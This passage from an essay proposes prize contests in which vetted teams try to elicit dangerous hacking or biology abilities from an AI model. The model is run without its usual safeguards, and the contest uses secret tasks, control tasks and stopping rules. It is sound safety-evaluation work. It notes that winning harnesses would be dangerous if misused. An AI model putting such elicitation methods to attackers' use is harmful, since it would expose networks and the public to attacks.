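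For a safety decision, the second count matters more. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) treats a substitute task as adequate if failing it implies that the corresponding danger is not a concern. A contest should therefore use steps that a real attacker could not avoid, and make them no harder than in a real attack. A low score after serious effort would then be reassuring. A high score would be a reason for caution, though it would not prove that the model could carry out an attack. The template also warns that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model is bad at, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer choose them.

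### What the safer designs give up

The simplest precaution is to use harmless substitute tasks, such as breaking into a made-up company's network or planning work with a harmless microbe. But a score on the substitute is informative only if the methods that raise it would also work on the dangerous task. The better the substitute, the more dangerous the winning harness will be if misused, so using a harmless task doesn't make it safe to publish everything.

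Sponsors could admit only people they have vetted. Rethink Priorities sketched a version in which about 20 people pass background checks, sign confidentiality agreements and spend a week working on site, for prizes of up to $100,000. It estimated the cost at $260,000 plus four months of staff time. Developers could give these people access they would never give the public, such as permission to train the model further. But sponsors who relied on an invitation list would have missed the best agent in Palisade's contest. Open applications followed by checks would let in some people the sponsors don't know, but recruitment and vetting would take several months, which is a long time given how often developers replace their models.

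Keeping the results secret limits the spread of methods, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results and makes it easier for a developer to ignore bad news. Entrants also lose the publicity, so the sponsor probably has to pay them more. Rethink Priorities suggests publishing entries by default and having the judges explain publicly whenever they withhold one. A sponsor could also publish the scores and hours but not the harnesses, though this would still reveal that the ability exists.

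A fourth option is to pay for forecasts of the score a model will reach after serious elicitation. The UK AISI thinks elicitation experiments may be a cheap way to predict what future models will do. Forecasters don't have to build anything dangerous, but they also don't discover how to bring the ability out, and somebody still has to do the elicitation to settle the forecasts. If they make only a weak effort, a low forecast will win, whatever the model can really do. The sponsor could keep costs down by collecting forecasts on 20 tasks, then picking four at random for a trusted team to work very hard on. This would give forecasters a reason to take all 20 seriously.

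### One possible contest

Hacking is the best field for trying such a prize first, because computers can check the results and defenders can act on them. For biology, forecasts and a small vetted team seem safer than any open call.

In this sketch, an organiser with no stake in the model's release chooses one fixed version of the model and sets up a network disconnected from the internet. The developer supplies the model without its usual safeguards and promises not to ban entrants for their requests to it. The organiser writes 60 secret tasks, each a necessary step in one kind of attack, and announces in advance what score counts as dangerous.

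The organizer mixes in 20 control tasks that it has already got this model to do with an unpublished harness, but that the model fails with an ordinary one. The share of controls that entrants solve shows how good their search is, much as the oil drums in the Air France search showed what the sonar could detect. Such controls seem possible to make, since a researcher at ARC Evals (now METR) told Rethink Priorities in 2023 that the group knew of abilities that existing models had but that were difficult to demonstrate.

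Anyone may apply, but applicants have to pass a background check and beat a standard harness on harmless public puzzles. The organiser accepts twelve teams and pays each for 160 hours of work, so that strong candidates don't depend on winning a prize to be paid. At AISI's hourly rates, this would cost roughly £190,000 to £380,000 before prizes. The organiser publishes how many specialists it approached and how many declined.

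The servers record every run and its token count, and teams log their hours and each method they try. Hours are a crude measure, and Open Philanthropy lists how to measure human effort in elicitation as an open question. The list of methods is at least as useful, because it shows whether the twelve teams searched in different ways or all tried the same thing.

Teams develop their harnesses on separate practice tasks and get one total score on the secret tasks each week. The contest ends when all of these conditions hold:

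- The best score has risen by less than two points in three weeks.
- Quadrupling the token limit adds less than two points.
- Reviewers find no remaining failures that an obvious repair would fix.

The condition on tokens follows a check in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code showed little sign of levelling off within 8 million tokens, so the researcher ran the test again with 32 million. The last condition draws on METR's (2024) guidelines for sorting failures by whether more elicitation could fix them. Teams might hide their progress until the final day, which would create a false plateau, so part of the prize money goes to the leader every week. If the score is still rising after 16 weeks, the organiser stops anyway and reports the search as unfinished.

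Suppose the teams solve 18 of the 20 controls but never reach the dangerous score. If the controls are typical of hidden abilities, the search had about a 90% chance of finding the dangerous ability if the model has it. A reader who began with a 30% estimate that the model has it should now be at about 4%. With only 20 controls, the true detection rate could be as low as 68%, which would leave the reader at 12%. Both estimates are probably too low, because the organiser was able to elicit the control abilities itself and other abilities may be harder to elicit.

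The organiser could then say that twelve vetted teams had spent 48 expert-weeks on this version of the model, and that attackers with similar skills and budgets probably could not elicit the ability. It could not rule out that someone could train the model to do it, because the entrants changed only the harness. It also could not rule out success by a government with its own secret collection of software flaws, a case that *Safety case template for frontier AI* raises. The organiser should date the result, since elicitation methods may improve. The template suggests watching public leaderboards for new methods, and a harness that sharply raised the scores of similar models would be a good reason to run the contest again.
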